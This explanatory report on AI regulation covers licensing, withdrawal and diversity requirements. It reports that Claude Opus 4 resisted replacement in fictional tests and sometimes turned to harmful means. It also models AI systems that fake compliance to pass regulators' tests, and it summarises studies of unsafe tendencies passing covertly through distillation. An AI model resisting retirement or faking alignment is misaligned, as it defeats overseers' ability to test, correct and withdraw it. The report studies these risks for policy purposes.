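Other proposals were still taking shape. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies as well as let the government block unsafe models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announces the outline of a bill with mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress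 from January 2027, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor was reworking the bill and might proceed without her Republican co-author.

The case for a true licence rests on harm that nobody can undo. An opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if someone can pay for the damage afterwards, which is impossible after a catastrophe. This argument is persuasive for a model that could help cause mass deaths, but less so for a gradual rise in flattery, which a provider can at least partly reverse, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

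Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has endorsed Jayapal's charter. According to Broadband Breakfast, she compares AI companies with banks, pharmaceutical firms and nuclear plants, which must accept government conditions before they can operate. The comparison fits AI companies better than it fits the values of their systems. Regulators can measure a bank's capital, and drug regulators have decades of experience with clinical trials, but there is no agreed, comparable measure of how honest an AI system should be.

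Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises this problem about a related proposal to make labs evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. Private evaluators are one answer, but Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, contends that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Clearances matter for weapons tests, but outside evaluators could test for flattery without them.

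Critics of stricter controls also warn that slowing US development would make the country less competitive, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes. The deadline for the NSA review addresses this concern by limiting a developer's wait to 60 days. Even that wait may be a heavy burden for a company that updates its model every month, and the company would have a reason to argue that each update is too small to count as a substantial modification. The cost of obtaining a licence may also favour large companies and so make the market more concentrated.

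### How large the penalty should be

Even a regulator with the right criteria can favour systems that only appear to meet them. In a paper on human-AI coevolution, Lo and Zhao model an authority that restricts the growth of AI systems it judges to be "self-directed", meaning they put all their resources into their own replication. The penalty π is the fraction of its growth that a penalised system loses. The authority misjudges a fraction ε of systems, so it penalises some good ones and lets some bad ones through.

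The model has four types of system, and each passes on its behaviour unchanged:

- Self-directed systems serve only their own growth and avoid the penalty only when the authority makes a mistake.
- Compliant systems spend a fraction c of their resources on serving people, and sometimes suffer the penalty by mistake.
- Display systems are self-directed but pay a cost c_D to look compliant.
- Escape systems pay a cost c_E to spread through channels that the authority doesn't control.

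A type's growth factor is its size in one cycle of training and deployment divided by its size in the previous cycle. The table gives each factor as a fraction of m, the growth of a self-directed system with no penalty. Lo and Zhao set c and ε at 0.10, c_D at 0.15 and c_E at 0.20. The values in the last column come from their formulas with a penalty of 1.

| Type | Growth factor ÷ m | π = 0.1 | π = 0.3 | π = 0.9 | π = 1 |
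|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 1 − (1 − ε)π | **0.910** | 0.730 | 0.190 | 0.100 |
| Compliant | (1 − c)(1 − επ) | 0.891 | **0.873** | 0.819 | 0.810 |
| Display | 1 − c_D | 0.850 | 0.850 | **0.850** | **0.850** |
| Escape | 1 − c_E | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Compliant systems outgrow self-directed ones when (1 − c)(1 − επ) is greater than 1 − (1 − ε)π. This requires the penalty π to exceed c/(1 − 2ε + cε), which is 0.10/0.81, or about 0.123. With a perfect test, the penalty would only have to exceed the 10% reduction in growth from compliance. Errors raise the bound because some self-directed systems escape the penalty and some compliant ones receive it.

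The upper bound comes from comparing compliance with display, which of the two ways to avoid the penalty slows growth less. Compliant systems grow faster when (1 − c)(1 − επ) is greater than 1 − c_D, so π must be below (c_D − c)/(ε(1 − c)), which is 0.05/0.09, or about 0.556. Faking through display reduces growth by 15% however large the penalty is. Compliance reduces it by 10%, and mistaken penalties reduce it further as π increases. Above 0.556, mistaken penalties slow compliant systems so much that faking systems grow faster.

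Refusing a licence corresponds to a penalty of 1, well above the upper bound, so under these assumptions a strict licence would favour fakes. One alternative is a graded licence, which imposes a smaller penalty by admitting a doubtful system to a small number of users. Better tests would also help. If the error rate fell from 10% to 5%, any penalty above about 0.11, including 1, would favour compliance. At error rates above 27%, no penalty would favour compliance.

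The upper bound depends heavily on assuming that the authority never catches a display system. If an audit exposed 5% of them and the penalty were 1, their growth factor would fall from 0.85 to about 0.81, slightly below that of compliant systems. Random checks of licensed products could therefore do more good than a harsher entry test, even if they caught few display systems.

Some of these differences take a long time to matter. At a penalty of 0.3, compliant systems double relative to self-directed ones in about four cycles, but doubling relative to display systems takes about 26 cycles, or 6.5 to 26 years if a cycle lasts three months to a year. A regulator might see self-directed systems disappear quickly and think the licence was working, while display systems kept almost all of their share.

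### Why alignment can erode once controls end

Lo and Zhao then ask what happens when AI systems can spread without human permission. If display systems, which only appeared aligned, dominated under the controls, that appearance disappears at once. If compliant systems dominated, the outcome depends on whether serving people still helps systems spread.

In the model, serving people can benefit AI systems as a form of insurance. A shared failure, such as a fault in infrastructure that many copies use, occasionally hits a whole lineage. If people are more willing to restore systems that have served them, those systems recover better. Serving people is purely a disadvantage when they restore all systems alike and offer no other rewards.

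If full alignment puts a lineage at a 5% disadvantage per cycle and failures are rare, its size relative to a self-directed lineage falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its starting value over a human generation of 50 cycles. If the two started out equal, the aligned lineage would end with about 7% of the combined total. If it started with 99%, it would still have about 88%, so a strong majority built up under controls would delay the aligned lineage's decline into a minority.

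The decline can also be slow when people favour helpful systems, but not strongly enough to keep them dominant. In three simulated cases, the average share of aligned actions stayed at 87% or more during the first human generation without controls, although its final value was between 20% and 48%. The median time to come within five percentage points of that value ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles. Good behaviour in the first years after a licensing law lapsed would therefore be poor evidence that the law was no longer needed.

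Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the parameters are hard to estimate. They also note that their model leaves out the companies that decide which systems to build. This omission matters a lot for licensing, because a company whose system failed a test would probably retrain it within weeks, long before selection had much effect. Retraining could improve the system's behaviour or only its test results. The penalty analysis also leaves out shared failures and customer rewards. If customers paid more for honest systems, penalties might not be needed to keep systems honest.

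### Selecting systems by their test scores

Lo and Zhao assume that faking exists and examine when it succeeds. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates how deceptive traits spread when developers use test scores to choose which models to build on.

Each simulated model holds a fixed number of "beliefs". A belief has an alignment signal, a, which is how good it looks on a test, and a true value, v, which is how much good it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm (a is positive and v is negative). Each test question activates some of the beliefs. The model's score on the question is the average of their alignment signals, weighted by how strongly the question activates each belief, and its fitness is its average score across questions. A model with higher fitness is more likely to leave copies in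 the next generation. The model's true value is the sum of v over all its beliefs, which the test never measures directly.

In the simplest version, a single number ρ sets the correlation between a and v. With no correlation, selection raised the share of deceptive beliefs from a quarter to an average of 34.7%, while with a perfect correlation the final share was zero. Changing how strongly the scores affected reproduction made little difference, with the final share staying between 19% and 21% across the settings Eicher compared. For a licensing authority, this suggests that measuring the right thing matters more than giving the test great weight.

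A second version draws beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs look good and are beneficial, neutral beliefs score low on both appearance and benefit, and deceptive beliefs look as good as benign ones but do harm. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, the final share of deceptive beliefs averaged 31.8% over 50 runs, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. This is probably because selection removed the low-scoring neutral beliefs but could not separate deceptive beliefs from benign ones.

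However, the deceptive share must have been higher than 10% at the start, so it did not simply triple. The 10% is the size of the deceptive cluster alone, and some beliefs in the neutral cluster also have a positive signal and a negative value.

Eicher also tested ways to reduce deception, but against a separate baseline, so the reductions can't be subtracted from the 32%. Making the test track true value more closely over time cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. On its own, adding questions that targeted common deceptive beliefs reduced the models' true value. The best result came from combining both measures with mutation, which replaces some inherited beliefs with new ones. This cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, while test scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all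 three are necessary.

The simulation treats beliefs as separate items with fixed effects and assumes all evaluators are alike. It uses no data from AI companies, so 32% is not an estimate for real models. It also rewards every extra point on the test, whereas a licence usually has a pass mark and gives no advantage for scoring above it. A pass mark should create less pressure to look perfect, but it can't distinguish benign systems from deceptive ones that also pass.

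### Changes after approval

A licence depends on a test of the system on a single day. Suppose the regulator licenses assistant A at 10% flattery and refuses B at 30%. Over the next year, A's updates and growing memory raise its flattery to 25%. The average is now above the 20% limit, although every system in use has a licence and no users have moved. All of the shift is within-system change, which an entry test doesn't affect. Users also can't switch to B, even if it has improved since.

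A duty to reapply covers only part of this problem. Under the American AI Security Act, a series of small updates might never count as a substantial modification, depending on how that term is interpreted. A threshold based on computing power, like the EU's for companies that modify another provider's model, would miss brief training that changes behaviour a great deal. China's filing rules for algorithms require providers to report changes to the filed information within ten working days, which keeps the record up to date but doesn't repeat the test. The notes an assistant writes about its users may also alter its behaviour without anyone making a change to report.

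A law could go further and forbid changes. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which members of Congress introduced in September 2026, would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning covered systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Until then, a developer apparently couldn't retrain a model even to correct a fault.

A better approach is to license a specific version, together with its instructions, tools and memory settings, and to keep testing the product that people use. Jayapal's framework includes such testing by government officials and certified nonprofits. The tests would have to use the same limits as the original approval, and they would catch a change only after some users had experienced it.

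## Withdrawing models from use

If a licensed system gets worse, the provider or a regulator can withdraw it. Withdrawal reduces a model's usage share to zero, but its effect on average behaviour depends on where the users go:

change in mean = q × (z_new − z_old)

Here q is the withdrawn model's share of use, z_old is its rate of flattery (or of any other tendency), and z_new is the average rate of the systems its users move to. In the earlier example, assistant B ended the year with 70% of use and flattered in 32% of its answers, compared with 14% for A. If B's provider withdrew it and everyone moved to A, average flattery would fall by 12.6 points. If they moved instead to a successor that flattered as often as B, the average wouldn't change.

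### How a withdrawal proceeds

Providers usually withdraw a model in stages, which affect its share at different times.

| Step | Effect on the model's influence |
|---|---|
| Notice | Small, as a few customers leave early |
| Migration to other models | Usually most of the fall in share |
| End of access in the app | Ends the remaining use there, but not in products built on the API |
| End of access through the API | Ends use in other companies' products |
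| Storage or deletion of the weights | None at the time, but deletion prevents a return |

Developers who use the API generally get more warning than people who use the app. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster withdrawal. Developers may get only two weeks' notice for preview models. OpenAI's *Model release notes* list 2026 sunset periods in ChatGPT of 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3.

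A provider can also close a model to new customers before shutting it down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that only existing customers could use GPT-4-32K from June 2024, a year before its shutdown. Even a shutdown may not end all use, because OpenAI lets some developers arrange dedicated capacity for a model afterwards.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

The best-documented withdrawal of a popular model is GPT-4o's. The dates below come from OpenAI's notices and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

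| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | Released GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days |
| August 7, 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users |
| Within days | Restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after protests |
| January 29, 2026 | Announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT |
| February 13, 2026 | Retired it from ordinary use in ChatGPT |
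| February 17, 2026 | Removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API alias for the version used in ChatGPT |
| April 3, 2026 | Set as the last day for GPT-4o in business customers' custom GPTs (assistants with saved instructions) |
| October 23, 2026 | Set as the shutdown date for the May 2024 snapshot |
| January 14, 2027 | Set as the shutdown date for the last two snapshots, from August and November 2024 |

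OpenAI (2026) said in its January announcement that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could select it, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select it. GPT-4o's share of conversations may also have been higher than 0.1% if its remaining users were unusually active.

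Even so, the final retirement can have had little direct effect on average flattery. Replacing a model that has a 0.1% share with one that flatters 20 percentage points less often would lower the average by only 0.02 points. Most of GPT-4o's influence in ChatGPT had probably ended in August 2025, when OpenAI changed the default. Someone who wants to reduce a model's influence quickly should therefore look first at the default setting and then at the retirement date.

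Developers kept access to GPT-4o after February 2026, but not to every version. In March 2025 OpenAI had said it planned to bring the improvements in ChatGPT's version to a dated model, but it had not done so by the time of Wu's study. The newest fixed snapshot was still the one from November 2024. Developers who wanted to preserve the later version's behaviour had no snapshot of it to use, and researchers can no longer compare new models with that version through the API.

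OpenAI's deprecation page, as of mid-November 2026, confirms the January 2027 shutdown and lists the notice date as October 14, 2026. That is three months' notice, half the stated minimum for generally available models, and the page gives no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period. One thread on OpenAI's developer forum is a complaint that the shutdown comes "without required notice", and another is a request to keep GPT-4.1 until there is "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement".

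### Demand for a trait the developer wanted to reduce

OpenAI had already rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025 for excessive flattery. Wu notes that the company also listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Many of those who protested wanted the older model because of how it treated them.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that includes Lai's nine days, and used GPT-4o mini to sort them. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model, and a post could count towards two reasons. Trust or an ongoing relationship appeared in 37% of them, the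 model's style or the quality of its answers in 31%, users' rights in 29%, and the lack of an adequate substitute in 28%.

These figures describe only the GPT-4o users who protested. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. The figures also don't separate demand for GPT-4o's flattery from demand for its other traits, because people who valued its warmth or had built a business around its writing style got the flattery too. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said some users had never had anyone support them before.

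VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports a harsher view, that the campaign was evidence of a problem because the model had shaped its users into resisting its retirement. This view may be right, in which case a model can keep its share of usage without planning to. But people also protest when ordinary software changes without their consent. Lai found that posts complaining about lost choice were more likely to use the language of rights, which is as consistent with a dispute over control as with dependence.

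The protest also influenced GPT-4o's successors. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2", which offer settings for warmth and enthusiasm. In terms of the Price equation, OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's w, but some of the traits that made it popular could return in later models through Δz. A model can be warm without flattering users, so a provider that responds to such demand should measure warmth and flattery separately.

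### Anthropic's promise to preserve retired models

Most retired models can no longer be used, but their weights may still exist. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it about its development and use and record any preferences it states about future models, but doesn't promise to act on them.

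Anthropic gives four reasons for treating retirement as costly:

- Some models have taken misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement.
- Some users value a particular model even after a more capable one appears.
- Researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

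The safety concern comes from fictional test scenarios in which a new model was going to replace Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4 argued for staying in service, especially when the replacement did not share its values. It strongly favoured ethical means, but resorted to harmful behaviour when the scenario left no other option. If such behaviour ever succeeded outside a test, it would directly undermine withdrawal, because the model being withdrawn would help decide its own usage share.

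Anthropic hopes that a gentler retirement will give models less reason for such behaviour, alongside training that addresses it. This is plausible, but the announcement reports no test showing that a model behaves better when told about the promise. The practical case for keeping weights is stronger. A provider that has deleted them can't restore the old model if its successor fails, or rerun old tests on it when the questions or the judge change.

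Anthropic first tried the interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers about retirement were generally neutral. The answers included a request for more support for users attached to a particular model, and Anthropic published a guidance page in response.

*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its app and, on request, through the API. After the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections, Anthropic also agreed to publish weekly essays by it for at least three months. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because users and staff were fond of it, and has not committed to doing the same for other models. The cost of serving old models rises roughly in line with their number.

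Someone monitoring a population of AI systems therefore can't assume that a retired model's share is zero. Opus 3 still contributes to the average whenever people use it, unlike a model whose weights are only kept in storage.

### What survives a withdrawal

A provider controls access to its own servers, so its power to withdraw a model ends where copies and descendants run elsewhere.

| What remains | What happens to it when the original is withdrawn |
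|---|---|
| Copies of open weights | They keep working on the computers of anyone who downloaded them |
| Fine-tuned versions on the provider's servers | They usually end too, as at OpenAI, where they follow the base model's shutdown date |
| Fine-tuned versions of open models | They keep working wherever their owners run them |
| Models distilled from the original's answers | They keep working, because they have their own weights |
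| Saved instructions and memory | They can move to a successor |

Models with open weights are the hardest to withdraw, because developers and hosting sites can stop distributing the weights but can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. Models derived from them are also hard to find, since the family trees on Hugging Face show only the relationships that developers chose to record.

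Saved text can also carry a retired model's habits over to its successor. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that custom GPTs built on a retired model move automatically to the closest newer one. An instruction in a custom GPT to praise everything the user writes would therefore shape the successor's answers. Users can move text themselves. Lai cites research on the shutdown of Soulmate, a companion app, in which some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion's persona on another service. If a withdrawal is meant to end a harmful tendency, the provider should test the successor with the old instructions and memory loaded, not only in its default state.

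### Subliminal learning

A model can also pass on a tendency through training data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explained the design of the experiment and repeated it with open models.

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats.
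2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student" on the remaining lists, without the instruction about animals.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

Nief and colleagues trained each student model on 10,000 number lists, then tested it with 50 questions, each asked 100 times. In one setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training, although the word "wolf" never appeared in the training lists.

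Cloud and colleagues explain this by the weights that teacher and student have in common. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ to them. The change alters the teacher's outputs on the number task by about JΔ, where J is a matrix recording how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce its squared error against the teacher's outputs, the step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is then

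Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

which is a square and can't be negative. Learning to imitate the numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, and the trait may come along. If the two start from different weights, the same change Δ can mean something quite different in the student, and the argument guarantees nothing.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on context, since the wolf student's rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when they removed the standing instructions it had seen during training.

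However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. Some of the signal came from how often each number occurred. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies, the new lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo, another model family. The effect is probably more than an artefact, but it clearly varies with the model and the training method.

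### Transfer between different base models

If transfer from a teacher model to a student requires that both were fine-tuned from the same base model, an investigator deciding which models to withdraw could limit the search for affected descendants to one family. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required a shared base model. Tang and colleagues tested this condition by varying what the two models had in common.

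| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The rise is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal, compared with a control student trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much weaker without one. Larger models show the same pattern. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number lists. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000.

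Models may pass on capabilities in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a Qwen student became much better at counting letters, reaching 59.8% accuracy, after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated requests. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, about the same as before training.

Number lists carry unusually little information, though. Companies that distil a model normally train on its full written answers, which can pass on tendencies even to a model with a different base. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of human harm in pursuit of a goal, and another to avoid them. Both versions then answered the same science and mathematics questions. The researchers kept only the questions that both could answer correctly, and trained smaller models on the answers.

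The students then took a test in which an AI agent must choose between its operational goal and avoiding harm to people.

| Student | Avoided harm, cautious teacher | Avoided harm, harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% |

Granite is made by IBM, so this tendency passed from one company's model to another's through correct answers to harmless questions. The effect was weaker when the teacher was a Mistral model, and almost absent when that teacher was paired with Granite as the student. Other kinds of safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, did not transfer consistently.

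Cleaning the training data helps only partly. The two teachers would have chosen different words at about 2% of the tokens in the answers. Leaving these tokens out of training closed 59% of the gap between Granite's two students, but only 29% of the gap for Qwen. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the difference. Later training to prefer safe choices made the students more cautious, but students of the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than students of the unmodified Qwen model.

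In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student agents also picked up unsafe tendencies, even though the filtered examples showed milder actions than an unbiased model would take. A student that only copied those actions should have become more cautious. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment can pass to a student even when the teacher only scores the student's own text.

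In all these experiments the researchers gave the teacher a trait on purpose, so the results don't show how much of a retired product's flattery survives in models trained on its answers. They do show that an investigator can't rule out the trait in a descendant by reading its training data or checking that it has a different base model. The descendant itself needs to be tested and, if it fails, withdrawn too. Until then, the tendency remains in the population in proportion to how much the descendant is used.

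### The risk of moving everyone at once

Withdrawal can also make the average worse. A new model normally gains users gradually, which gives people time to notice its faults. When a provider retires an old model and moves its users to the successor, the successor gets a large share of users before people have had that time.

Suppose a model that accounts for 40% of all AI use flatters users in 10% of its answers. Its successor has a fault that the tests missed, and flatters them in 30%. If the provider moves everyone to the successor in one day, the share of flattering answers across all models rises by 8 percentage points. If it first moves a random 5% of the model's users, the share rises by only 0.4 points, and the provider can compare the two groups before moving the rest.

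A quick rollback is possible only while the old model is still running. After the shutdown, the developer can still restore the model from preserved weights, but this may be slow because the computers that served it may be doing other work and business customers may have rewritten their software for the successor.

When OpenAI withdraws a model from the ChatGPT app, many users move to a newer one without choosing to. When it retired GPT-4o, it transferred existing conversations to newer models. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that Enterprise and Edu workspaces switch to the newest models automatically, although customers can turn on older ones for a limited time. A withdrawal that moves users automatically therefore needs the same review as an update.

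Developers have to choose a replacement themselves, but a provider's recommendation can still lead them all to choose the same model. On January 14, 2027, OpenAI is due to shut down the last versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini in the API. It recommends replacing all four with GPT-6 Luna. If most developers follow this advice, products that relied on four different models will share whatever faults Luna has.

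OpenAI advises developers to send typical requests to the old and new models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. The comparison should include tendencies such as flattery and rule-breaking, which developers could easily miss if they check only whether the software still works. Because this takes time, short notice of a withdrawal is a safety problem as well as an inconvenience.

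If the old model is the dangerous one, a slow migration leaves people exposed to it while the provider tests the replacement. The provider can instead move users quickly to a model that is already in wide use, even if it is less capable than the planned successor. The widely used model's faults are more likely to be known, and the successor can then go through a staged release without a deadline.

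## Requiring a diversity of models

When one model replaces several, as GPT-6 Luna may do in January 2027, any fault in it can affect everyone who depended on the old ones. A diversity requirement limits this risk by keeping several different models in use.

If one model handles all use in a domain and an update raises its rate of flattering answers by 10 percentage points, the rate across the domain also rises by 10 points. If five models had equal shares of that use and only one received such an update, the rate across the domain would rise by 2 points.

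Diversity doesn't lower the rise a regulator should expect over the long run. Suppose each model independently has a 10% chance of such an update in any year.

| | One model | Five independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rise in a year | 1 point | 1 point |
| Chance of any rise | 10% | 41% |
| Chance of a 10-point rise | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

The regulator accepts more frequent small failures to make large ones very rare. This is a good trade when society can cope with one faulty system but not with all of them failing together, as with the software that hospitals use to sort emergency patients. Requiring a diversity of models does not reduce the risk for someone who uses a single assistant, who still has a 10% chance of getting the full 10 points.

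### What a requirement could demand

| Requirement | What it guards against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Different developers | One company's bad update or outage | Developers who build on the same open model, or distil from one another |
| Different base models | Faults in shared weights | Base models trained on much the same text |
| Different training data or methods | Faults that models learn from a common source | Differences on paper that barely affect behaviour |
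| A cap on one model's share of a critical use | A large effect from any single update | Faults that several models share |

The cap gives the simplest guarantee. If no model may handle more than 40% of a critical use, an update that shifts one model by 10 points can't move the average by more than 4 points. But someone has to measure the shares and decide where the excess use should go. A hospital network or government department can do both through its contracts, whereas a cap on a consumer app would mean turning users away.

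Financial authorities have identified the risk of many firms relying on similar models, but none appears to require a diversity of models. The EU's watchdog for systemic financial risk, the ESRB (2025), lists "model uniformity" among the features of AI that can worsen such risk, along with the difficulty of monitoring AI and the small number of providers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, warns in its June 2026 consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that reliance on common models can lead many firms to act alike and so deepen a market crisis.

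The FSB suggests that firms record which AI providers they depend on and, for important uses, plan an exit, such as moving to another provider or doing the work by hand. These suggestions aren't binding, and the FSB says it doesn't intend them to influence which AI technology a firm adopts. They also apply to each firm separately, so if every bank relied on the same model and had the same backup, each could have a sound exit plan while the system as a whole had no diversity.

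Regulators would also need better data. In October 2025 the FSB reported that dependence on outside providers and correlated market behaviour were particularly hard to monitor. PYMNTS, a payments news site, describes a survey in which 76% of financial institutions said they relied on OpenAI. Firms could name several providers, so the figure doesn't give OpenAI's share of use, which regulators would need to know to apply a cap.

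There is reason to think firms won't diversify enough without a rule. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a theoretical result from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). A shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker, yet the correlated failures it causes can leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. A bank that picks the most accurate model doesn't pay for the extra risk it adds to the system.

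### How correlation removes the benefit

The five-model calculation assumed that bad updates strike independently. Let σ be the standard deviation of one model's yearly change in flattery, n the number of models with equal shares, and r the correlation between any two models' changes. The variance of the average change is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

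If the models are independent, r is zero and the variance is σ²/n. Therefore, n correlated models reduce the variance only as much as n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent models would.

| Correlation r | Five models are worth | A hundred models are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

However many models there are, they can't give more protection than 1/r independent models, where r is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred models give slightly less protection than two independent ones, so a regulator should care more about reducing the correlation than about adding models.

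A shared base model or training method can raise the correlation. If five developers begin to reward their models for high user ratings, all five models may become more flattering in the same year, even if the companies have no contact.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority when the outputs differ. This should make the system highly reliable if the versions fail independently.

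*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. After each version passed 200 test cases, the researchers ran it on a million more.

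The programs were very reliable, with 23 of the 27 succeeding on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. Eight programs failed at once on each of two cases.

Separating the teams didn't prevent this, since the common faults found in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. For example, more than one programmer forgot one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, that three points on a straight line can form.

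Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations that may also apply to AI: some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and testing may remove unusual faults but leave the common ones. If every AI developer runs the same release tests, the models that pass will tend to share whatever faults those tests miss.

The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it is useless. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are trying the method again now that language models make extra versions cheap to produce. If one model writes every version, its tendencies become another common cause of failure.

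### Shared mistakes among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong.

| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
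| Same wrong answer if models chose among wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |

Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

They then used a regression to estimate how much different features of a pair raised its agreement. The last row below is the sum of the regression's three accuracy terms.

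| Feature of the pair | HuggingFace (points) | Helm (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

A rule requiring different developers and architectures would therefore reduce shared mistakes, but most of the agreement would remain. The accuracy result is more troubling for a regulator, because buyers want accurate models. A hospital that wanted models with different mistakes might have to accept a less accurate one.

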